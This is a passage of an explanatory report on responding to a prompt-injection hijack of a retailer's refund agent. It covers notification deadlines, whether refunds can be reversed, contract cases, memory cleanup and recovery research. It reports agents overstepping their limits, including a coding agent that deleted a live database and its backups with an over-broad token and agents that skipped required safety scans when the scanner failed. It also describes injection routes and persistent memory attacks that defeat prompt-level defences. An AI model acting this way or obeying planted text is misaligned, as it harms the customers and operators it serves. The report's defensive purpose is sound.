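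| Rule | Who must report | What starts the clock | Deadline | Does a hijack count if nobody stole data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data under EU law | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours | Only if it altered, destroyed or lost personal data in a way that puts people at risk |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Important organisations in listed sectors | Awareness of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | Yes, if the disruption, loss or harm to others is serious enough |
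| DORA | EU financial firms | Classification of an incident as major | 4 hours, and no later than 24 hours after awareness | Yes, if it meets the criteria |
| US securities rule | Public companies | A decision that the incident is material to investors | 4 business days | Yes, if it is material |
| US banking rule | Banks with a federal regulator | A decision that a serious computer-security incident has occurred | 36 hours | Yes, if it disrupts, or is likely to disrupt, important operations |
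| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Many companies in 16 sectors, as proposed | Reasonable belief that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours, not yet in force | Yes, if it is substantial |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A known or likely link between the system and a serious incident | At once, and normally within 15 days of awareness | Yes, if it causes one of the listed serious harms |

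Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes the unlawful alteration of data. A hijack that redirected customers' messages by changing their addresses could count even if the attacker never copied the database. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, considers a company aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the retailer established at noon on Monday that the agent had emailed customers' details to an outsider, it would have until noon on Thursday to notify the regulator. It could send an incomplete notice and add details later. It would also have to tell the customers without undue delay if the risk to them was high.

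In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches. That proposal is separate from the AI Act amendment of July 2026, so it is safer to plan for 72 hours.

CoSAI describes attacks on a model's confidentiality, integrity or accessibility as breaches, which is too broad for a legal test. If the hidden text only makes the agent overpay, the retailer has had a security incident, but probably not one it must report under the GDPR. CoSAI also notes that all 50 US states have their own breach notification laws, so the retailer's lawyers need to know where the affected customers live.

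NIS2 may cover the retailer if it runs an online marketplace for other sellers. For such companies, EU rules treat an incident as significant if it causes a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. If one euro equalled one dollar, losses from the hijack would take about 231 days to reach €500,000 in one product line, but less than three days if it spread to every line. The rules also count losses an incident could cause, so lawyers have to ask security how far the hijack could have spread, as well as what it has cost so far.

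The US securities rule leaves more to the company's judgement, since the four business days begin only when the company decides that the incident is material. It must decide without unreasonable delay. A loss of $6,480 would hardly matter to a large retailer's investors, but a leak of millions of customers' details might. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* advises involving lawyers in assessing an incident from the start, so that they and the security team work from the same facts.

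CIRCIA is the least settled of these rules. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still under review on 11 November, with no effective date. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect in early 2027. The proposed definition of a reportable incident includes harm to the integrity of information, so a hijack could qualify even if no data leaked, but only if its effects were substantial. A large retailer would probably be covered, although Mondaq cautions that the final definition of who must report could change.

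Until then, companies outside the federal government can report voluntarily to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. According to MeriTalk, companies use the form that CISA updated on 9 November to indicate whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. Prompt injection doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so a useful report would describe it in plain words.

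White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems under Chapter III of the EU AI Act now begin on 2 December 2027. The incident-reporting duty in Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in Chapter III. It therefore probably has little practical effect before the new date, though a company with such a system should get legal advice. Meghnagi and colleagues cite Article 73 as a reason 2026 is a turning point for incident response, but they don't mention the delay.

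An ordinary refund agent is unlikely to be high-risk. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of stand-alone high-risk uses. It also notes that the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, including reporting duties for the largest ones, were not delayed. Those duties do not apply to a retailer that rents such a model.

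The amendment also changes who receives some reports. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, becomes the only supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms and of systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It will also receive serious incident reports. A retailer large enough to run such a platform should find out before an incident where its reports would go.

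### What exercises have measured

Many organisations recommend practising for AI incidents, but there is little published evidence of how well companies hand them over. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises in which participants talked through a simulated incident. CISA reports that the first, in June 2024, lasted four hours and involved more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. In the second, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for working together.

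Both exercises dealt mainly with sharing information between organisations. CISA describes their aims, such as examining how companies respond to a multi-stage AI incident, but gives no response times or error rates. The exercises therefore can't show how long a company's security team would take to tell the head of refunds.

In 2026 SANS, a security training institute, published nine readiness questions based on an attack that an AI agent carried out in July. SANS doesn't name the company attacked, but its account matches the Hugging Face breach. The agent issued about 20,000 commands, and the defenders' alarms went off over a weekend but didn't page anyone on call. According to SANS, the agent worked slowly along several paths, so no single event looked severe enough to trigger a page.

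Some of the nine questions would be useful to the retailer. One is whether anyone would be paged within the hour if a slow attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Another is whether the company has practised handling two serious incidents in the same week, when both might need the same commander. A third is whom the company should call, and what it owes its customers, if a supplier's internal test breaks into the company's systems. Only this third question mentions customers, and none of the nine covers who may decide about their money.

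SANS calls the nine questions a self-check rather than an audit, and links the answers to courses it sells. The questions are better than guesses because they come from one real incident, but the answers are only a team's own assessment of itself, even if it answers yes to all nine.

Surveys have the same weakness. Meghnagi and colleagues, of the consulting firm Deloitte, cite the firm's finding that 74% of organisations expect to use AI agents at least moderately by 2027, while 21% claim to have mature governance for them. The first figure is a forecast, the second is companies' opinion of their own governance, and neither measures how quickly anyone can contain a hijack. Deloitte also sells help with the problem.

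The retailer can collect better evidence from its own drills. CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, hands-on drills with measured response times, and larger exercises in which business staff take part and practise regulatory notices. For a hijack, the organisers could add 40 invented generous refunds to a copy of the payment records, without telling the responders which ones. They would then measure:

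- how long the alarm takes to reach a person, and how long that person takes to reach the head of refunds
- how many of the 40 refunds appear on the transaction list, and how many genuine ones appear there by mistake
- whether the right person makes each decision
- whether legal staff identify the correct start of each deadline

Some drills should begin with a call from finance instead of an alarm, and some should happen at night or when the usual commander is away. Passing four quarterly drills in a row doesn't prove that a team is reliable, because a team that succeeds only half the time would still do so about 6% of the time. The measured times are useful even when the team passes. For example, if the head of refunds hears about the hold three hours after it begins, about 50 customers are already waiting.

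## Can the transactions already made be undone?

By noon on Monday, the retailer's tool is holding 51 generous refunds, and the agent has paid another 120 in the affected product line. The held refunds need only a decision, because the money hasn't left the retailer. Nearly all of them come from other product lines, where nothing suggests a hijack, so the head of refunds can pay whatever staff would normally approve. The 120 payments are harder to deal with, because the hijack caused about 108 of them, nobody knows which, and the customers already have the money.

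### What can be undone, and for how long

| Kind of action | Examples | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be deleted or cancelled | A queued refund, a draft order, a false note in memory | Delete it | Anything that people or other agents did because of it |
| Can be reversed within a time limit | A card refund that hasn't settled, a deleted database in its recovery period | Cancel or restore it before the deadline | Little, if the team acts in time |
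| Can only be offset | A settled refund, an order the supplier has shipped | A new charge, or a return at the retailer's expense | Fees, delay and a second entry in the accounts |
| Can't be undone | An email to a customer, disclosed personal data | Send a correction, replace exposed passwords | The recipient still has the information |

An action can move down the table as time passes. A retailer can usually cancel a card refund until the card network settles it, which often happens within a day or so. Instant bank transfers are normally final within seconds, after which the sender can only ask for the money back. On the ACH network, which carries most routine bank transfers in the US, a sender can reverse certain errors, such as a wrong amount, within five banking days. A refund that the retailer's own agent approved probably would not count as such an error.

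To correct a settled refund, the retailer needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. If the agent refunded $60 too much, the retailer would have to collect $60 from the customer. Charging the card again generally requires the customer's permission. Without it, the correction may be a second wrong payment, which the customer can dispute with the bank.

Emails and data disclosures are harder to undo. Outlook can recall a message from a colleague's mailbox, but not from a customer's. A company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but a customer's date of birth can't be changed, so it can still be misused after a leak.

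Restoring a database from a backup undoes good work along with bad. If the retailer restored its refund records to Friday at 9 a.m., it would erase 60,000 decisions to get rid of 108 bad ones. The customers would still have their refunds, but the records would no longer show that the retailer had paid them.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions as compensable, partially compensable or non-compensable before an agent takes them, and requires explicit authorisation for non-compensable actions. It also points out that undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents. For example, if the refund agent recorded a return that never happened, a stock agent might already have offered the missing item for sale.

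The retailer can also give itself time to cancel risky payments by delaying them. If its tool had waited 24 hours before sending any generous refund, 40 of the 120 would still have been unpaid at 9 a.m. on Monday, saving about $2,160. A 72-hour wait would have saved all $6,480, but it would also make about 400 customers a day wait three days for refunds the retailer is happy to give.

### The PocketOS deletion and Railway's 48 hours

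PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database in spring 2026 without any attacker being involved. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* relays the founder's account. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a mismatched credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. That call deleted both the live database and its backups, which the founder said took nine seconds.

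Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the customer's account. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. The agent instead used the programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately and could not be undone.

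Another Railway customer ran into this difference before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer asks for the return of a volume deleted on 13 April. An employee replies that deletion through the interface is immediate and permanent, and that the 48 hours apply only to the dashboard. But Railway later recovered PocketOS's data, so it is worth asking a supplier for help even when its documentation describes a deletion as permanent.

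Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice dated 1 May, extends the 48-hour recovery period to deletions made through the programming interface. Abdelwahab says the company now also delays deleting the backups. Both changes would help after a hijack too, but 48 hours is short for a company that closes at weekends. The retailer took 72 hours to respond, so anything the agent deleted in the first 24 would have been unrecoverable. A longer period would be safer if the agent's credentials don't let it empty the recovery store.

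### Why resetting the agent isn't enough

Clearing an agent's conversation and restarting from an earlier point removes the hostile text from the model's context, but the refund, the email and the changed address remain in other systems. Rolling back the message history "does not roll back the world", as El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) write in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*.

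A reset can cause new harm. An agent that has lost its record of paying a refund may pay it again. The refund tool can prevent this by giving each payment a fixed identifier, based on the order and the item, and refusing a second payment with the same identifier. If the poisoned page is still there, the restarted agent will also read it again.

El Hamraoui and colleagues sort failures into three types. In the first, the agent only read things and the cause was a temporary error, so a reset is enough. In the second, the agent only read things but the cause is still present, so the restarted agent also needs a warning. In the third, the agent changed something outside itself, so someone must repair each change as well as reset the agent.

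Under one definition, a change is irreversible if the agent has no way to restore the earlier state with the information available at the time, so good records can make an action reversible. For example, if the refund agent overwrote a customer's address, the retailer can restore the old address only if it kept a copy.

### A method that walks a run back

In August 2026 El Hamraoui and colleagues published a method for deciding what to do after an agent has left its task, whether because of hostile text or its own mistake. A small language model, separate from the agent, examines the record of the run:

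1. An outside detector supplies the step where the trouble seems to have begun.
2. The small model judges whether that step fits the original task, then moves back to the step before it.
3. For each step that doesn't fit, it lists the changes the agent actually made and leaves out failed attempts.
4. It finds out which applications those changes affected, reads their documentation and sorts the changes into reversible and irreversible.
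5. Once it has found several fitting steps in a row, it stops. It then either resets the conversation to just before the trouble or sends a report to a person.

The method doesn't repair changes. If the agent made any during the faulty steps, the case goes to a person. El Hamraoui and colleagues leave automatic repair to future work, so for now the sorting in step 4 only provides information for that person.

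They tested the method on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated collection of email, payment, music and other applications. They inserted a malicious instruction that sent the agent off to do a different task, and they used only read-only cases. The agent ran on GPT-4o in one set of tests and on the weaker GPT-4o-mini in another. The small model was Granite 3.3 with 2 billion parameters, trained for this job. The figures are task completion rates:

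| Test | No attack | Attack, no recovery | Recovery with the small model | Recovery with the agent's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause gone after a reset, GPT-4o agent | 35.3% | 0% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Cause still present, GPT-4o agent | 42.5% | 0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Cause still present, GPT-4o-mini agent | 20.0% | 0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |

For the stronger agent, the small model restored most of the lost performance. The weaker agent often failed to use the warning it received after the reset. Recovery with GPT-4o beat the run without an attack, but probably by chance, since a difference of 7.5 percentage points is only three of the 40 tasks. Without the special training, the same small model recovered nothing.

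The small model's judgement of whether a change is reversible matters most to a company but has the weakest support. Another language model graded these judgements, and training raised their average score only from 0.72 to 0.78 out of 1. El Hamraoui and colleagues warn that the small model may invent a way to undo something and that the grader might not notice. The method also relies on the detector to identify where the trouble began, and assumes that every later step is off task.

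Every refund the agent pays is a change, so the method would send all 120 of the retailer's cases to a person. But like other checks that compare an agent's actions with its task, it might not flag the refunds.

### Checking actions before they take effect

Other researchers borrow an idea from databases, where a program can group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea to a whole agent run. The run becomes final only if it meets the task's conditions and follows certain rules. Otherwise the system rolls back the agent's actions or compensates for them. For the retailer, one such rule could be the limit on total refunds per order.

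Payments and emails don't fit this model well because they leave the company's own systems. An older technique for handling them, the saga, was proposed by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem in 1987 and pairs each step with a compensating action. Suppose the refund agent records a return, pays the customer and sends a confirmation. To undo this, the retailer works backwards. It sends a correction, recovers the money and reopens the return.

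In a system called SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the work. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the model may pick the wrong action or fill in the wrong details, such as another customer's card. *POLAR* (2026) adds that people can audit such a rollback only after it has run. For a few common actions like refunds, the retailer would do better to have staff write and test the compensating actions in advance.

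Holding an action until something has checked it is safer still. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this between an agent and its tools. Suppose an AI agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the bookings go through at once because it can cancel them later, perhaps for a fee, but it holds the email until the whole task is ready. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

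In one test, Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail during 30 customer-service tasks. With Atomix, the agent finished 17 tasks (57%) without leaving stray changes behind. Most alternatives did so in 0% to 7% of tasks, but restarting from a saved checkpoint did about as well as Atomix, with 16 tasks. In another test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have been sent and released all 500 that should have been. With no leaks in 500 attempts, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

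These were accidental failures, and a hijack may involve no failure at all. When the retailer's agent reads the poisoned page and pays a late return, each step works, so Atomix would release the refund. A check supplied by the company has to decide whether an action makes sense. The retailer would have to add its refund policy to that check, which would amount to the same thing as the cap in its refund tool. Atomix also depends on correct labels. If someone labels an instant bank transfer as reversible, Atomix will send it immediately and won't be able to get the money back.

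*Cordon* (2026) goes further by evaluating all of a task's held actions together, including where their data came from and who authorised them. This could catch a refund whose justification traces back to a customer review. The hard part is again writing a rule that distinguishes a review from a genuine policy change.

Few systems offer a way to undo an agent's actions yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking every external action to the records that justified it, so a company that later finds a bad record can list the actions it led to. *UndoBench* (2026) tests an agent's ability to recover from faults separately from its ability to finish a task, but only in simulated software, and evidence on undoing real payments is missing.

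### Which refunds should the retailer reverse?

For each day of the hijack, a blanket reversal would have these effects if every customer repaid the excess:

| Reversal | Money collected per day | Part that the hijack caused | Customers wrongly charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All generous refunds in the affected line | $2,400 | $2,160 | About 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All generous refunds in the company | $26,160 | $2,160 | About 400 of 436 (92%) |

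The wider reversal recovers no more of the stolen money, and it takes $24,000 from customers whom the retailer meant to treat generously. Over the three days before the hold, it would wrong about 1,200 people instead of 12. A company-wide reversal would make sense only if the hijack had affected refunds everywhere, and the steady 2% rate in other lines is good evidence that it hadn't.

Even the narrower reversal is hard to justify without checking each refund. Staff could review all 120 for $480, at $4 each, and decide which ones they would have granted without the attacker's text. They can't establish what caused each refund, but they can make this decision without knowing. If a customer was two days late because of a hospital stay, and the retailer normally accepts that reason, the refund should stand even if the agent had read the attacker's text.

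Reversing the other 108 may still not be worthwhile. Suppose it costs $15 to contact a customer, half of those contacted repay, and each customer who leaves in annoyance costs $200 in future profit. The retailer would collect $3,240 and spend $1,620 on contacts and $480 on the review, leaving $1,140. If six of the 108 customers left, the retailer would lose $1,200 in future profit, which is more than it gained.

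The result depends much more on the size of each overpayment than on the number of customers. If the average excess were $600, the retailer would still gain money overall even if all 108 customers left. It could therefore let customers keep overpayments below a threshold and ask for larger ones back. Before it asks, it needs to know whether it has a right to the money.

### When can a company cancel a deal its software made?

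The best-known case on trades between computer programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to place most of the standing orders on it. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which stopped placing orders. Six days later, so few orders remained that the exchange wrongly calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans. It then automatically bought the currency Ether for them at the best price on offer.

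The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a fallback price when the market was empty. The fallback was 10 bitcoins for one Ether, about 250 times the market price of 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for Ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

The court ruled by a majority that Quoine had broken its contract, which described a completed order as irreversible. Quoine cited a risk notice on its website that allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found no term in the contract that gave it this right.

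Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a mistake by one side can cancel a contract under either of two rules. The stricter rule applies if the mistake concerns a term of the contract and the other side actually knows about it. The more flexible rule applies if the other side knew or should have known about the mistake and also behaved unconscionably.

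A program has no knowledge, so the court looked at what its programmer knew. The court considered the whole period from writing the program to making the trade, so that nobody could discover an error and quietly profit from it through the software. B2C2's programmer had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm from unexpected events. He hadn't foreseen the buyers' mistake or tried to exploit it. The court also held that the buyers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms, since both programs had worked as designed.

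Quoine's last argument was that B2C2 would be unjustly enriched. The court accepted that B2C2 had gained a great deal, but held that a valid contract barred the claim. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have allowed cancellation where a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would see at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

The majority relied on the programs being deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A language model isn't deterministic, and nobody who built the refund agent intended it to obey instructions on a product page. A court might therefore reason differently about a hijack. But the case shows that an absurd price isn't enough by itself to cancel a deal, and that a notice on a website may not help.

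Article 8 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting offers a more direct test. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, adopted this model for national laws in 2024 and published it with a guide the following year. Article 7 first attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system, even if the result was unexpected. Under Article 8, the other party still can't rely on the action if both of these conditions hold:

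- the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it

UNCITRAL explains that Article 8 covers errors caused by third-party interference, which would seem to include prompt injection. It treats the article as a limited exception to the principle that a business bears the risk of the systems it uses. The parties can agree on different rules.

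The retailer would probably fail the second condition for most of its refunds. Shops sometimes accept late returns, so a customer who received $60 more than policy allows had little reason to suspect anything, although one who received $5,000 for a $50 kettle would have good reason to. It is less clear whether the retailer would meet the first condition, since a customer's lawyer could argue that companies now know about prompt injection and should expect it to succeed occasionally. The Model Law also has no force until a country enacts it, and countries may leave out Article 8.

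Where no special rule applies, ordinary law may still help. In many common-law countries, a company can recover money it paid by mistake, although a recipient who has innocently spent it may have a defence. If the agent paid $110 instead of $50, the extra $60 looks like a mistaken payment. But if it told a customer that the retailer would accept a late return, and the customer sent the goods back, the retailer may have made a binding agreement.

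A customer may also be able to rely on what an agent wrote. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a man he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, ruled this out. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and saw no reason a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages.

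The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case involved no attacker. But the ruling suggests that the retailer can't rely on its written refund policy alone. It also gives the retailer a practical reason to stop the agent from promising a refund while the tool is still holding the payment.

There seems to be no reported ruling yet on a deal made by a hijacked language-model agent. Until then, companies can reduce the uncertainty through their contracts. The retailer could include a term in the contract itself, not only in a notice, that lets it correct obvious errors by automated systems within a few days. For deals between businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms being drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not adopted them as of the May draft.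 Consumer terms face stricter limits because many countries refuse to enforce unfair ones.

### Attackers, knowing beneficiaries and innocent customers

The retailer has the strongest case for taking money back from the attacker and any accomplices. They committed fraud, so they have no honest expectation of keeping the money, and letting them keep it would fund the next attack. But the retailer has to identify them first. The account that edited the page may belong to someone whose password the attacker stole, and that person could be owed help instead of a demand for repayment. An early demand may also warn the attacker, so the head of refunds should check with security before contacting any suspect.

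Some customers who didn't plant the text still realised that something was wrong and took advantage of it. In an earlier Singapore case, *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a website mistakenly offered laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six buyers ordered 1,606 of them. The court held that the buyers knew the price was a mistake and that the contracts were void. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal repeated that a court can infer knowledge from the circumstances, and that deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge.

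For the retailer, the equivalent is a customer who requests refunds on ten old orders in one night, or who tells others online how to get the money. Reversing these refunds is fair, and ignoring them would encourage more people to do the same next time. A single generous refund does not prove that the customer deliberately took advantage. If the evidence is weak, the retailer can ask for an explanation before it asks for the money back, because a false accusation could cost it far more than $60.

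Most of the 108 customers are probably innocent. The main argument for asking them to repay is that they received money they weren't due, and the retailer's other customers or its owners will otherwise bear the loss. This is somewhat persuasive when the amounts are large. But the retailer chose to let an agent make these decisions, and it was better placed than its customers to prevent the mistake. Some customers may also have spent the money, or returned goods because the agent told them to. If the retailer had to honour every error, however large, one injection could ruin it, so a limit on what it must honour is reasonable.

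The same reasoning applies to suppliers. If the purchasing agent ordered 500 kettles because of what it read on the page, the supplier may have packed and shipped them in good faith. The retailer could ask to cancel and offer to cover the supplier's costs. If the supplier refuses, paying for the kettles and selling them may cost less than a lawsuit that the retailer could lose.

Compensation is the right remedy for people the hijack left worse off. The hidden text made the agent more generous to some customers, but the agent may also have refused refunds that others deserved. Staff should check the remaining requests on the list for wrongful refusals. In OpenAI's vending-machine test, the attacker had the agent cancel another customer's order. Someone in that position is owed the order or its value, and an apology. A customer whose data leaked may need more than a refund, such as help replacing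 passwords or watching for fraud.

Because the average excess is $60, the retailer's best choice is probably to honour innocent customers' refunds, pursue clear abuse and avoid saying anything to customers that might sound like an accusation. This would cost at most $6,480. The head of refunds should still record each overpayment as a loss from the hijack, not as an ordinary refund. Otherwise the accounts will show a sudden rise in goodwill payments, and someone may later treat the higher figure as normal.

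## When is it safe to turn the agent back on?

On Monday afternoon the retailer's agent is still deciding refunds under tight limits, and two hours without signs of hijacking suggest that the team blocked the right page. Before lifting the limits, the team has to eradicate the hijack, which means removing its cause and anything it left behind. It then has to test whether the removal worked.

### What the team has to remove

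| What may remain | What to do | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The poisoned page and its copies | Restore the last clean version, delete stored copies and secure the account that made the edit | Search all pages for the text and for other edits from that account |
| Saved memory | Delete notes from runs that read the page, and anything the agent wrote from those notes | Look at what a new session loads, then test its decisions |
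| Retrieval indexes | Rebuild them from clean documents | Search them for the old text |
| Altered tool descriptions | Put back the reviewed versions | Compare each file's digital fingerprint with the reviewed copy |
| New credentials and accounts | Revoke any that appeared after Friday at 9 a.m. and that no employee can explain | Try to use each one |
| Scheduled jobs and outside triggers | Delete those that nobody can explain | Watch for runs that nobody started |
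| Other agents that received the text | Clean their memory and redo work based on the page | Search their logs again after the cleanup |

Correcting the page doesn't correct the agent's retrieval index, the searchable store from which it fetches passages of documents. In CoSAI's sample playbook for poisoned document labels, staff remove the item from the index, review its labels and rebuild the index from the approved version.

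Agents that never read the page may have received its contents from another agent. *PropGuard* (2026), a repair method for groups of agents, chooses the repair based on where the problem started. If an agent's memory is poisoned, the method removes the injected passages and has the agent answer again. If a tool returned hostile text, the method discards that result and calls the tool again if the task requires it. The retailer's purchasing agent should therefore redo any order it based on the page, using the clean version.

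The quickest way to clean the refund agent's memory is to restore a copy saved before 9 a.m. on Friday. That would lose three days of legitimate notes, and the old copy may contain details that customers have since asked the retailer to delete. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes that any rollback keep later deletions and withdrawn permissions in force.

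### Why the hijack can outlast the page

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens after someone removes the hostile source. In one session, an agent read material containing an unauthorised rule, such as an instruction to name a different payee in future expense summaries. The researchers then removed the material but left the agent's memory intact, and gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. They ran each of 288 such cases three times on each of four combinations of agent and model.

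When the agent had saved a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the combination. In about 56%, it followed the rule, completed the task and showed no odd behaviour. A supervisor who checked only whether the agent was working properly would have missed these cases.

The rates apply only after an agent has saved the rule, and the test made saving more likely by asking the agent to adopt a workflow convention. The models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are also old. But the effect lasted in a separate test, where GPT-5 followed saved rules in 70% of cases immediately after saving them and in 60% after four unrelated sessions.

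Deleting a bad note works much better than telling the agent to ignore it. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes how an agent can relapse after such a correction because it retrieves the same note during a later task. In *MemPoison* (2026), researchers deleted a known poisoned entry and repeated the tasks. More than 90% of the responses that had followed the entry were now clean.

Finding every entry is harder. According to the survey of memory security, one memory can leave traces in conversation logs, summaries, indexes, lessons the agent has drawn from experience, and memory stores it shares with other agents. Searching for suspicious wording can also miss false statements written in ordinary language.

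The team can instead search by origin. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agent memory, comes with a recovery tool that removes every entry from sources the operator distrusts. It also sets aside entries from trusted sources if they read like instructions. The operator can preview the deletions and reverse them later, in case the tool removes a clean entry.

How the agent writes its notes affects how much the team has to delete. The survey cites a test of LinEra, a system that deletes a source together with every memory derived from it. When the agent summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73% of the derived memories, and the agent's score on later questions fell by half. When it summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of them and the score barely changed. The retailer would do better with short notes, each tied to one request.

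### Zombie Agents: hostile text that stays in memory

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, February 2026) examined injections designed to last, using web agents that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The agents first visited a hostile page while doing ordinary tasks. They then did 20 unrelated tasks, and the researchers counted how often the agents carried out the attacker's commands.

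Some of the agents had sliding-window memory, which keeps recent text and drops the oldest. Ordinary injections disappeared once newer text had filled the window. The persistent version led the agent to keep renewing it, so it was still present in every round. A team therefore can't count on hostile text to drop out of memory on its own.

The other agents had retrieval memory, a database from which they fetched entries that seemed relevant to the task. After 300 exposures, the 3,000-entry database held about 240 copies of the persistent text, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When an agent fetched 50 entries, about 23 of them were hostile, even though the task was unrelated to the original page.

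If the retailer's agent had saved notes at the same rate, its 608 runs on the poisoned page would have left nearly 500 copies. A search that found 95% of them would miss about 24. This is a good reason to delete entries by origin or restore an earlier backup instead of searching for individual entries.

Yang and colleagues tested three defences that change only the text sent to the model:

- repeating the user's task after the outside content
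- warning the model that someone may try to change the task
- marking where outside content begins and ends, and telling the model to obey nothing inside the marks

The attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time against each defence, a drop of only about 10 to 15 percentage points. The marking defence had an obvious gap because the researchers' prompt put marks around the web page but not the retrieved memory, so any hostile text in memory was left unmarked.

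Summarising the agents' history did more to reduce the attack's success, which fell from about 77% when agents stored their history word for word to roughly 3% to 15% when they condensed it into lessons. Even the lower rates are far too high for an agent that makes payments. The experiments used two small, fast models and an agent that could run commands on a computer, so the rates may differ for a refund agent. Yang and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from and checking any tool call that memory has influenced.

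### Why blocking one wording doesn't close the route

The team could add the attacker's sentence to a filter, but the attacker can rephrase it, translate it or replace it with a false fact. AIR's automatic blocking rules have the same weakness when they describe the last incident too narrowly.

The attacker's instruction may be in a picture, which a filter that reads only text would miss. In another part of the MemHarmBench study, Wang and colleagues put the instruction in a picture on a seller's page. Claude Haiku 5.5 saved the rule in 52.5% of cases and later chose the attacker's product in 40.0%. It chose that product in 42.5% of cases when the same instruction was ordinary text, and in 2.5% when the picture was harmless.

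Every version of the attack requires that the attacker can change content the agent reads and that this content can lead the agent to make a payment. To close the route, the retailer has to remove one of these conditions. If the attacker used a stolen password, the retailer can secure the account and have a second person approve changes to product pages. If the text was in a customer review, those steps won't help because anyone can post a review, so the retailer would have to keep reviews out of the agent's context.

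### How an agent can lose its safeguards after an error

Restarting the agent has its own risk, because services often fail while staff reconnect them. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, November 2026) examined what agents do when a safeguard stops responding. For example, an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it, but the scanner is down. A safe agent would find another scanner or stop, while an unsafe one would upload the report anyway.

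The researchers ran seven models on 12 tasks that involved editing files, uploading them or querying databases. They made services fail in some of the 756 runs, then checked what the agents had actually done. Nobody injected any instructions. The table covers runs that ended normally:

| Condition | Runs | Runs with a required protection missing | Runs that dropped a protection after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
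| No failures | 251 | 84 (33.5%) | None |
| Random failures | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Failures of the protection service | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

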